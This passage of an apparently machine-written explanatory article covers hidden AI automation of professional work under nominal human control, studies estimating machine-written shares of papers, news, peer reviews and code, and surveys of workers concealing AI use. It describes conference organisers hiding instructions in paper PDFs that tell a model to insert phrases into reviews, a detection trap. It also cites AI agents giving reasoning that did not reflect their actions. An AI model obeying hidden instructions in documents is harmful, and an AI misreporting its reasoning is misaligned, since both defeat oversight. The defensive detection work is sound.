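# Hidden Automation of Cognitive Work under Nominal Human Control

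## What is hidden automation, and from whom is it hidden?

Hidden automation occurs when an AI system does most of the cognitive work of a task (reading the material, weighing it, reaching a conclusion, writing it up) while clients, employers, regulators or statisticians still take the result for a person's work. A person usually stays attached to the task, with a job title, a signature and a formal right to change the result. The subject grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field were observing operators of aircraft, industrial plants and remote vehicles decades before people used language models in offices. Lawyers and philosophers took up related questions in the 2010s, mostly about automated official decisions and autonomous weapons. Now that AI systems can write fluent text, the problem also arises in ordinary professional work.

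An invented example shows how the change can happen without any visible event. An analyst at an insurance company assesses commercial buildings. In the first year, she reads the surveyor's report, the owner's claims history and the flood map, decides how risky the building is and what premium to charge, then writes and signs a two-page assessment. She finishes about two a day. In the second year, the company installs an AI system that reads the same file and drafts the assessment for her to edit. She might delete a paragraph about sprinklers the building doesn't have or raise a premium, and she changes the recommendation in about one draft in five. By the third year, sixty drafts a day arrive in a queue, each with a recommended premium and an approve button. She has eight minutes for each if she does nothing else, and most get far less. Her title, her contract and the signature on the assessments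 have stayed the same throughout, and a property owner who kept the letters from all three years could not tell from them which process had produced each one.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a machine carries out a task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined it for underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. An operator could store the steps for taking a nut off a bolt (grip, half-turn, tug, and another half-turn if the tug met too much force), start the sequence with one button, and take over by pulling the control stick. The operator gave up the hand movements but kept the judgement, and could easily check whether the nut had come off. The analyst in her third year has given up the judgement,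 and she has only text to check, where a wrong premium is hard to tell from a correct one.

The 1978 report also set out a ten-point scale for how a person and a computer can divide a decision. Most readers now know the scale from the later wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | The analyst |
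|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes every decision and takes every action | Year one |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Year two |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Year three |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | |
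| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | |

Between the second year and the third, the analyst moves up only one level, which seems too little given how much her work has changed. The scale measures who has the formal power to act, not how much thought the person puts in, so level 5 covers both an analyst who reads every file and one who clicks through sixty before lunch. If the company added a rule that any assessment still in the queue at six o'clock goes out automatically, she would be at level 6, even though the same letters would go out on most evenings.

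Parasuraman and colleagues addressed part of this difficulty by separating four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Under this classification, much of the change came in year two, earlier than one would infer from the queue. The system began to select and interpret the relevant parts of the file, and the analyst edited a conclusion based on a selection she had not made. If the draft omits an old fire, she has to open the file to find it. By year three, the only step still left to her is approval.

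Critics of the scale also object that a single line from manual to automatic cannot represent work that is both highly automated and firmly under a person's control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. In the analyst's case, the levels are a useful record of what the company has formally delegated, but determining whether she controls anything requires a different test.

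### Nominal and real control

A person has real control only if they have enough understanding, time and power to change the outcome when it is wrong. In year three the analyst still has the power, but she has lost most of the time, and her understanding then tends to fade because she no longer reads surveyors' reports. She is left with nominal control, a formal right to decide that has little effect on what the company decides.

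Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, ask whether it matters that a person appears to be in charge of a decision, separately from whether one really is. They count a person as "in the loop" when a machine does the initial sorting of cases and the person then has some meaningful influence over particular ones, which can mean anything from moving a case up the queue to overriding the result. Programmers and product designers do not count. Crossing appearance with fact gives them four situations:

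- In *manifest humanity* a person decides and everyone can see it, as in most traditional court hearings.
- In *full automation* no person decides and nobody supposes otherwise, as in a lottery.
- In *faux automation* a process looks automatic and people do the work behind it. Their examples include a food delivery robot in Berkeley that depended on workers in Colombia, who sent it directions every five to ten seconds.
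- In *skeuomorphic humanity* a person seems to decide and a machine really does. The term comes from design, where a skeuomorph is a once-functional feature that survives as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera.

Chatbots and synthetic voices are the more obvious cases of skeuomorphic humanity, but a living person can also be ornamental. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns away a driver because his insurance card is digital rather than paper. The clerk may be sympathetic but has no authority to make an exception.

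The analyst in year three is in a similar position to that clerk, except that she can still depart from the rules on any file at any time, and her company could truthfully tell a regulator so. Her influence has lapsed through disuse, but an outsider who checked her formal powers would find them intact. The article's fourfold scheme does not handle this case well. The article partly acknowledges this in a footnote, noting that involvement comes in degrees and that people may correctly see that a human is in the loop while misjudging what the human does there. In professional work done with AI, this is close to the standard case.

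They see two main harms when the appearance of human involvement doesn't match the fact. People on the receiving end misjudge their chances of contesting a decision, because a human face suggests a chance to appeal that may not exist. And the public cannot sensibly debate whether to automate a kind of decision if it does not know that somebody already has. They allow that the appearance of a person can also do some good. Many people would want to hear a grave diagnosis from a person, whatever the source of the prediction, and a familiar human role can ease the move to a new system. Neither defence fits the insurance case well, because the property owner relies on the signature as evidence that somebody competent looked at the building.

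A different test comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with reasons why a person's presence is not enough. The person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the morally important part. Or they may lack information and options, as when the job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase the paper takes from earlier work on weapons. Even someone who makes a substantial causal difference may not be able to understand what the system can and cannot do.

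They propose two necessary conditions in place of presence, both adapted from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of "guidance control". Under that theory, people are responsible for actions that come from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. The *tracking* condition is that the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The *tracing* condition is that every outcome should be traceable to at least one person along the chain of design and operation. Later accounts of the theory add that this person must understand both the system's capabilities and their own responsibility for its behaviour.

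Suppose a warehouse owner builds a flood wall. In year one, the assessment changes because the analyst reads about the wall. In year three, tracking holds if the system picks up the wall and adjusts the premium as the company's underwriters would wish, which a good system may well do. The tracking condition doesn't require the analyst to read anything. Tracing is harder to satisfy, because the analyst signed the letter but cannot explain the figure. The condition may still hold if a colleague can explain it, such as someone who tested the system against past claims and knows where it tends to go wrong, though the letter is then signed by the wrong person. If there is no such colleague, tracing fails.

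So the two accounts can disagree about the same queue. By the standard of *Strange Loops*, which leaves designers and testers out, there is hardly a human in the loop in year three. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could find the queue under meaningful human control, exercised from the testing department. Their conditions suit the question of whether the company runs its system responsibly. The narrower definition is the better one for deciding whether the person who signed did what a signature implies, and that is the question hidden automation raises. (The law has tests of its own for human involvement, which belong with the question of who answers for the work.)

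### Signing what somebody else wrote

Ministers have long signed letters that officials drafted, and chief executives sign reports written by people they have never met. Someone who sees no problem with the analyst's third year could say that she is simply in the same position as a minister.

That is a fair description of the signature, but what lies behind it is different. The minister relies on an official who has read the file, can answer a question about it the next morning, can refuse to write something false and has a career to lose. The reasoning can therefore be traced to a person one step removed from the minister. In the analyst's case, there may be nobody who has thought about this particular warehouse. She can ask the system to explain its figure, but the answer may be unreliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work in which AI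 agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direct human involvement, gave reasoning that did not reflect what had driven their actions.

Most people also know that a minister doesn't compose every letter, whereas a professional's signed assessment still implies that the professional did some of the assessing. Officials are scarce, which limits how much paper can reach the minister's desk, while the supply of machine drafts has no comparable limit. An unsure official will often hedge a sentence or leave a note in the margin, but a language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point to studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

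The older practice is not admirable either. A minister who signs a box of papers without reading them has no more real control than the analyst, but someone in the ministry has done the thinking behind them.

### Four observers

Automation can be plain to one observer and invisible to another, and what would reveal it differs from one to the next.

The client, here the property owner, sees only the letter. A line saying that the company uses AI would not help much, because it would be equally true in year two and year three. To tell those years apart, the owner would need to see which parts the analyst wrote or changed, whether she opened the underlying file, and how often she reverses such recommendations. Others who rely on the letter indirectly, such as a bank lending against the warehouse, see even less.

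The employer in this story bought the system and knows that it writes the drafts, but may not know that the analyst's review has become a formality. Its records show sixty approvals a day, and an approval looks the same whether she read the draft for ten minutes or not at all. A low override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject) is also ambiguous. If the analyst's rate falls from twenty per cent to one, either the drafts have improved or she has stopped checking them. To tell which, the company would have to see how she handles a draft that it knows from another source to be wrong. In other firms, the employer knows even less because the analyst brought in the AI system herself and told nobody.

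Official statistics are further removed from the work. Labour surveys cover occupation, employer, hours and pay, and apart from pay rises, the analyst gives the same answers three years running. Work that moves from a person to a machine within an unchanged job does not show up in those answers until it changes hours, wages or the number of analysts. Going from two assessments a day to sixty is a thirtyfold rise in output per worker, but a statistician would notice it only in figures that count assessments. Direct evidence would be a record of the tasks within the job, showing what the machine did at each step and how long the person spent on it.

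The automation may be hidden even from the worker. *The Inverse Mechanical Turk*, an undated newsletter essay, compares the present arrangement with the chess-playing "automaton" that Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled in 1770, which had a human player inside its cabinet: "Now we hide the machine behind the humans". The essay is commentary and offers little evidence of how common the arrangement is. The comparison is useful, but it fails in one respect. Unlike Kempelen's hidden player, who knew who was choosing the moves, the analyst may wrongly believe that she is still making the choices herself.

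Human-factors research gives some reason to expect this. In a 1997 review of studies of automation, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite other evidence against it, or failing to act on other evidence because the system recommended nothing. People can do either and still feel that they are using their own judgement, as when the analyst reads a draft, finds it sensible and agrees with it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and report that experienced programmers grew distant from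 the code they were supposed to review. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence on AI agents comes from programming, so it is uncertain how far it applies to insurance.

Making a small contribution can sustain people's belief that they did the work themselves. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues retell a possibly apocryphal story that an instant cake mix sold poorly until the manufacturer left out the dried egg and had customers add a fresh one, so that they could feel they had baked the cake. An analyst who changes a few words in each draft before approving it may similarly feel that they wrote it.

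To find out, she would have to form her own judgement before comparing it with the system's. She could read a few files a week without the draft and write down a premium for each. If her figure differs from the system's and she can say why, she is still assessing buildings, but by the third year she may be unable to produce a figure at all.

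## How much writing and code under human names is already machine-made?

Nobody can tell from one of the analyst's letters who did the thinking behind it, but somebody with every letter her company sent over the three years is better placed to judge. Language models use certain words more often than people do, so those words become more common across all the letters, even though a person might have written any one letter that contains them. Researchers use traces like these to estimate how much published text has passed through a model. The newest estimates are 89 per cent for biomedical journal articles in December 2025, about 9 per cent for American newspaper articles in the summer of 2025, and about 30 per cent for Python code by American open-source programmers at the end of 2024. These figures count different things, and none measures who did the thinking.

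### Estimating a share without judging any one document

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated a body of text as a mixture. Call P the probability distribution of texts that people write and Q the distribution of texts that a language model produces. A text drawn at random from the pile then comes from

(1 − α)P + αQ

where α is the machine share. The aim is to find α without deciding which texts belong to which part.

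Their material was peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. They collected reviews that people had certainly written, then gave a language model the same instructions and had it review papers too. For each adjective, they counted how often it occurred at least once in the human texts and in the machine texts. The probability of a whole text under P is the product of the probabilities of the adjectives it contains, multiplied by the probabilities that all the other adjectives are absent. Q works the same way. They then chose the α that makes the observed texts most probable, which means maximising

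L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

over all the texts xᵢ. With a single word, one can do this by hand. Suppose "commendable" occurs in 1 per cent of human reviews, 10 per cent of machine reviews and 1.9 per cent of a new batch. A machine share of 10 per cent would produce exactly that (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9), and no other share fits as well.

The weak point is Q, the assumed distribution of LLM text, because nobody knows which models people use or what they ask for. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024, one of which estimated the LLM share at 35 per cent and the other at 18 per cent.

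In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of LLM use without needing a sample of machine text. They adapted the method behind excess mortality, in which epidemiologists compare the deaths in a pandemic year with the number predicted from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they projected each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024 and looked for words that were more common than projected. During the COVID pandemic, nearly all the excess words were about content, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and nearly all the excess words were matters of style, a change that a new research topic would not produce.

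The excess gives a lower bound on the share of abstracts that went through a model. Suppose authors ran 400 of 1,000 abstracts through a model, and "crucial" appears in 5 per cent of untouched abstracts and 20 per cent of processed ones. Without models, 50 abstracts would contain the word. With them, 110 do (30 of the untouched 600 and 80 of the processed 400), so the excess is 60 abstracts, or 6 percentage points. At least 6 per cent must therefore have gone through a model, but the true share is 40 per cent. The excess is lower because most processed abstracts don't contain the word, and some of those that do would have contained it anyway. Kobak and colleagues raised the bound by counting abstracts with at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rare words and a separate list of ten common ones gave almost the same excess, and the researchers concluded that authors had used a model on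 at least 13.5 per cent of abstracts from 2024.

Holzwarth and colleagues turned this bound into an estimate. Let h be the share of human texts that contain a word from the list, m the same share for processed texts, and q the share actually observed. If β is the proportion of processed texts, then

q = (1 − β)h + βm, and so β = (q − h) / (m − h).

Nobody can observe m, but it cannot exceed 1, so β is at least (q − h) / (1 − h). A list long enough to catch nearly every processed text brings m close to 1 and the bound close to the true β. In the invented example, a list that catches half of the untouched abstracts and 95 per cent of the processed ones picks up 680 of the 1,000 abstracts. The bound is then (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 36 per cent, not far below the true share of 40 per cent. On simulated data with a known share, Holzwarth and colleagues recovered that share to within two percentage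 points.

### Journal articles

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1,194,287 open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, an American archive of biomedical literature. For full papers, their estimate rises from 19 per cent in 2023 to 52 per cent in 2024 and 77 per cent in 2025, reaching 89 per cent in December 2025. *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) had estimated 57 per cent for 2025, based on articles from four publishers. Holzwarth and colleagues consider that too low, because Siler's method assumes that people and models never use the marker words at the same rate.

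The 89 per cent includes any paper with signs of a model somewhere in it, and the median paper runs to more than 5,000 words. When Holzwarth and colleagues checked a random 255-word passage from each paper, they found signs of a model in 40 per cent of passages for December 2025. This is a better estimate of how much of the text involved a model, though it is probably low, since a short passage is less likely to contain the words that models overuse. Use also varied within papers, with signs of a model in 68 per cent of passages from discussion sections and 32 per cent of those from methods sections.

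The estimate depends heavily on the human baseline, meaning the share of papers that would contain a marker word without any model use, and a long word list makes it more sensitive to that baseline. Using one fixed list to compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues found marker words in 95 per cent of papers from 2025 and estimated model use at 68 per cent, which implies a baseline of about 84 per cent. If people had picked up enough of the vocabulary to raise the baseline to 88 per cent, the estimate would fall to 58 per cent, still more than half of the papers. They think such imitation is slower and weaker than direct editing by models, and they note that surveys of researchers also report high use.

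Much of this may be help with English. The 2025 estimate is 37 per cent for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72 per cent for the rest. It is 28 per cent for the United Kingdom and 85 per cent for South Korea. Kobak and colleagues had warned that such gaps may be misleading, because native speakers may use models just as often but be better at deleting telltale words.

### Newspapers, and the errors of a classifier

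A classifier is trained on examples of human and machine writing, then labels texts one at a time. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial classifier called Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the classifier. Pangram labelled 9.1 per cent of the articles as wholly or partly machine-generated. The rate was 1.7 per cent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic.

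Such labels are more trustworthy when machine writing is more common. Suppose an editor tests 10,000 articles, of which 100 are machine-written, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of machine text and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human text. She would get 90 correct flags and 99 false ones, so just over half the flags would be wrong. If 4,000 of the articles were machine-written, she would get 3,600 correct flags and 60 false ones, so about 98 per cent of the flags would be right.

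An estimate of the overall share can be accurate even when individual flags are not. The formula for β works here too, with a flag in place of a marker word. The estimate is the share flagged minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. In the first case, (1.89 − 1) / (90 − 1) gives the true 1 per cent.

To estimate how often Pangram raises false alarms, Russell and colleagues ran it on 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody had ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.10 per cent. At that rate, false alarms would explain fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flags in the main collection. But Pangram flagged only 0.71 per cent of articles in the news pages of the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, so about one in seven of those flags could be false. AI-written articles that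 Pangram missed are harder to count. On a sample of 1,000 articles, a second detector agreed with 98 per cent of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78 per cent of its "AI" labels. Russell and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to articles of mixed origin.

Readers could rarely have known that AI was used, because only seven of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, disclosed it. Of those newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. The study also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-generated and 100 that it had labelled human, and found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. The study can't show how anyone edited those 41 articles, but any editor who approved them didn't catch the errors.

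Statements by officials and companies appear in this audit only indirectly. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 44,803 opinion pieces from the three national papers. The share it flagged rose from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025, with the highest rates among politicians, executives and scientists and almost none among veteran columnists. Pangram classed one local news story as human-written except for a quotation about a grant for school grounds, which somebody had probably sent to the reporter ready-made. A machine-written sentence can therefore reach print under two human names, the speaker's and the reporter's. Estimating a rate for press releases or government statements would require a separate collection of them.

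### Peer reviews

Peer review is closer than journalism to the insurance analyst's job, because a conference wants a reviewer's judgement. Liang and colleagues estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and among reviewers who reported low confidence or did not reply to authors' responses. They found no significant evidence of such modification in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

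The figure that drew the most attention came two years later, from reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in AI. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran the reviews through EditLens, a newer Pangram detector that grades texts from fully human to fully AI-generated. EditLens rated 15,899 reviews as fully generated, out of the 75,800 counted in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR lets reviewers use a model if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output, but having one write the whole review may break the conference's code of ethics.

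Emi works for Pangram, so an outside comparison is useful. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces a rival detector that works at the level of meaning, and compares it with EditLens on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens classed 24 per cent of the reviews as generated, 32 per cent as refined by a model and 44 per cent as human. The rival detector classed 5 per cent as generated, 61 per cent as refined and 34 per cent as human. Nobody knows the true labels. Both detectors found some machine involvement in more than half of the reviews, but their estimates of the fully generated share differ almost fivefold. The 21 per cent figure should therefore carry much less weight than the finding that most reviews had some machine help.

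For 2026, ICML, another large AI conference, divided its reviewers between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how, to detect reviews written by a model, the organisers put an instruction in the PDF of every paper, invisible to human readers, that told any model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a person would almost never use both by chance.

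They caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban, checked each review by hand, and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. The 795 make up about 1 per cent of all reviews. This doesn't contradict the ICLR figures, because only reviewers under the ban could break it, and the trap worked only if they gave the PDF to a model and left the planted phrases in the review. Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only the most careless reviewers. The count is therefore a minimum, but a reliable one, since it includes almost no false alarms.

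### Code

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to distinguish human-written from machine-written functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. To get examples of both kinds that did the same job, they had one language model describe each human-written function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the machine-written one as more machine-like about 96 per cent of the time.

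They then applied it to 31 million Python functions contributed to GitHub, a site for sharing code, between 2019 and 2024. By December 2024, AI had written an estimated 30.1 per cent of the functions from contributors in the United States, compared with 24.3 per cent in Germany, 21.6 per cent in India and 11.7 per cent in China. The US estimate was around zero in 2020, so false positives cannot explain much of the rise. Programmers new to GitHub used AI for 41 per cent of their code, and the most experienced used it for 28 per cent.

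The sample covers only public projects in one language, and many Chinese programmers use a different site. The paper notes that the American figure is close to what Microsoft and Google have claimed for their own code. That figure is nearly two years old, and coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the share today is very probably higher.

Set side by side, the estimates differ as much in what they count as in what they found.

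| Material | Period | Method | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers (Holzwarth and colleagues) | December 2025 | Excess words | 89% | Papers with signs of a model anywhere |
| Passages from the same papers | December 2025 | Excess words | 40% | Random passages of 255 words |
| ICLR 2026 reviews (Emi) | Autumn 2025 | Classifier | 21% | Reviews labelled fully generated |
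| ICML 2026 reviews (Agarwal and colleagues) | Early 2026 | Hidden instructions | About 1% | Reviews caught breaking a ban |
| Newspaper articles (Russell and colleagues) | Summer 2025 | Classifier | 9.1% | Articles labelled wholly or partly generated |
| US Python functions (Daniotti and colleagues) | December 2024 | Classifier | 30.1% | Functions labelled as AI-written |

### Editing, translation and new models

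Editing can push an estimate in either direction. Deleting "delve" and "crucial" from a machine draft hides it from a count of telltale words, and perhaps from a classifier too. If someone writes a review herself and has a model smooth the grammar, the review may be counted as machine-touched. A detector with only two labels has to classify such a review as either human or machine. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used two labels on reviews for ICLR and *Nature Communications*. It describes its percentages as covering text with minimal human editing, and as probably underestimating AI-assisted reviewing.

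Translation causes a similar problem. If a Korean scientist writes a paper in Korean and has a model translate it, the English has the model's vocabulary, but the argument is still hers. Translation can also hide machine text. Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 English articles into twelve languages and found that Pangram's AI scores fell by 13 per cent on average. After translation, Pangram was much more likely to miss machine writing than to flag human writing. Translation alone is therefore less likely to explain why Pangram flagged 31 per cent of the non-English articles in American newspapers but only 8 per cent of the English ones.

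The marker words come from abstracts published in 2024 and may become less useful over time, since later models may have other habits. Classifiers have the same difficulty with new models when their training examples come from only a few. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* used one model to generate all its machine examples. Some writers now avoid the best-known marker words, which lowers the estimates, while others have picked them up in their own prose, which raises the estimates. The methods also rely mainly on text from before 2023 to show how people write unaided, and that sample gets older every year.

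### Touched by a machine, or thought by one?

Even a perfect detector could not reliably use the insurance company's letters to tell the analyst's second year, when she still edited the drafts, from her third, when she mostly approved them. It also could not identify an analyst who worked out every premium herself and then had a model write the letters.

A few of the studies offer indirect evidence about whether reviewers also hand over their judgement. Emi found that ICLR reviews with more AI involvement gave papers higher scores. He argues that reviewers must be handing over the judgement too, since the scores should be the same on average if they were only polishing their own opinions. That is possible, but Liang and colleagues had found heavier use among hurried and unconfident reviewers, who might be more generous with or without a model. The ICML evidence is stronger but covers only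 a small group. The organisers caught 51 people using a model in more than half of their reviews, and *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that these reviewers had probably outsourced the thinking too. Some may have read the papers and supplied their own verdicts, but reviewers who did that seem unlikely to have left planted phrases in review after review.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a direct measure of the human share of a single document, using information theory. In that theory, the less probable a text is, the more information it carries. Call the human input x (a prompt, notes or a draft) and the finished text y. The self-information I(y) is how surprising the text would be to the model without the input, and the mutual information I(x, y) is how much of that surprise disappears once the model has the input.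 The human contribution is the ratio

φ = I(x, y) / I(y).

Suppose a finished letter carries 1,000 bits of surprise. If the user typed only "write a flood assessment for a warehouse", the letter might still carry 900 bits given that prompt, so φ would be 10 per cent. If she pasted in a full draft for polishing, perhaps 200 bits would remain, so φ would be 80 per cent.

This measures who supplied the content, which is more informative than whether a machine touched the text, but it can be badly wrong about who exercised judgement. If the analyst pastes in the surveyor's report and asks the model for an assessment, most of the letter becomes predictable from the report, and her contribution scores high even though the model chose the premium. If she types "decline, the flood wall isn't finished" and the model expands that into two pages, she scores low despite having made the decision that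 matters. A premium is only a few digits long, so it hardly affects the ratio, whoever chooses it. The calculation also requires the prompt and the model's probabilities, which her employer would have to record.

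## Why do workers and firms conceal their use of AI?

Some employees use AI at work and keep quiet about it. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, calls them "secret cyborgs" and gave several reasons for their silence in *Detecting the Secret Cyborgs*, a June 2023 post on his blog One Useful Thing. For example, an employee who finds a way to automate 90 per cent of her job may wonder whether the company will fire 90 per cent of her coworkers if she tells her boss.

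Suppose the insurance analyst had found the AI system herself, and it cut her work from eight hours a day to two. She could spend the other six hours on difficult files or a second job, but if the company found out, it could give her four times as many files or keep only one analyst in four. She would need a very good offer to tell the company, and Mollick suggested that firms make one, such as a prize worth a year's salary or a guarantee that nobody will lose a job because of AI.

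Her fear of a heavier load would be reasonable. Mollman (2023), in *Wharton professor says employees are hiding A.I. use*, describes a leaked video in which the head of a marketing firm told staff that writing with AI took about 30 minutes of an eight-hour day, so they should put out 30 to 50 times as much. (His own figures would justify 16.)

Workers also hide their use of AI because it is banned. Mollick had met many people who got round a ban by using AI on their own phones, which they then had to hide as well. Elsewhere the rules are unclear. In the survey behind *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and 56 per cent had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Another reason to conceal AI use is that readers often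 value a letter or report more if they believe a person wrote it.

### What the surveys count

Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, with funding from the university and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The workplace results come from a smaller group of more than 32,000 workers (Gillespie and Lockey, *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns*). Among employees who use AI, 57 per cent had hidden their use in some way.

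Most of the other figures come from companies that sell workplace software. Ivanti's *Nearly a Third of Employees are Keeping Their AI-Driven Productivity a Secret* (2025) covers more than 6,000 office workers. WalkMe, owned by SAP, has published yearly surveys of Americans who use AI at work, including WalkMe (2025) and *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026). Atlassian surveyed American office workers in spring 2026. Slingshot's results appear in BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*.

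| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2025 | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Presenting AI content as their own or avoiding revealing AI use | 57% |
| Ivanti, 2025 | Office workers who use generative AI | Keeping it secret from their employer | 32% |
| WalkMe, July 2025 | 1,000 US workers who use AI | Having claimed not to use AI, to avoid judgement | 49% |
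| WalkMe, June 2026 | 2,037 US workers who use AI | Having passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
| Slingshot, reported by BetaNews | Employees | Keeping their AI use quiet | 45% |
| Atlassian, spring 2026 | 1,006 US knowledge workers | Not being entirely open with managers and peers | Just over 20% |

Much of the difference between these figures arises because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who once sent a client an AI-written email without mentioning it counts towards the 57 per cent, but not towards Ivanti's 32 per cent if her manager knows she uses AI. The 57 per cent also includes people who answered "rarely", and falls to about 40 per cent without them. Ivanti's 32 per cent is a share of only those employees who use generative AI. They make up 42 per cent of the employees surveyed, so secret users are about 13 per cent of all employees surveyed.

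Some workers who don't mention their AI use aren't trying to hide it. In the Slingshot survey, many of those over 28 saw no need to bring it up, while the youngest were more often worried about being judged or seeming to cut corners. Among the secret users Ivanti surveyed, 36 per cent liked having a "secret advantage", 30 per cent feared for their jobs, and 27 per cent didn't want people to question their ability.

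WalkMe sells tools for managing software, so it benefits from headlines about staff hiding their use of AI. Its 2026 release recommends building guidance into everyday applications, which is the kind of product it sells. This commercial interest is a reason to distrust the release's emphasis more than its counts. But people under-report behaviour that embarrasses them, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that their own figures may be too low for that reason.

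None of these surveys measures hidden automation directly, because they count one undisclosed AI-written email the same as a year of AI-written assessments that the analyst never read.

### What disclosure costs

Workers who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI are mostly right. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. People who disclosed that they had used AI were consistently trusted less than people who didn't. Evaluators who liked technology still penalised them, though slightly less. According to a summary from OBHDP (2025), the journal that published the research, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to people still expecting human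 effort in writing and thinking, and seeing work done another way as less legitimate.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) studied perceptions of competence and effort in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. As their earlier poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024) describes, employees expected to be seen as lazier and less competent if they got help from AI rather than from another source, and evaluators did judge them that way. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire AI users.

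People may think less of a worker for using AI, even in technical work. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found that people objected much less to AI for practical tasks such as coding than for tasks with social meaning. But *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers of identical code rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower if they believed that AI had helped. The penalty was greater for women and older workers.

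All of these experiments measure opinions about people who use AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) measured how workers respond to such opinions. Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to categorise 50 blurred images each. For each image, workers picked one of 16 categories, then saw a recommendation from an AI model that was right 85 per cent of the time. If it differed from their answer, they could switch to it. A human-resources specialist scored the workers afterwards, and a higher score improved their odds of a second job at double the pay. One group knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while the others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched.

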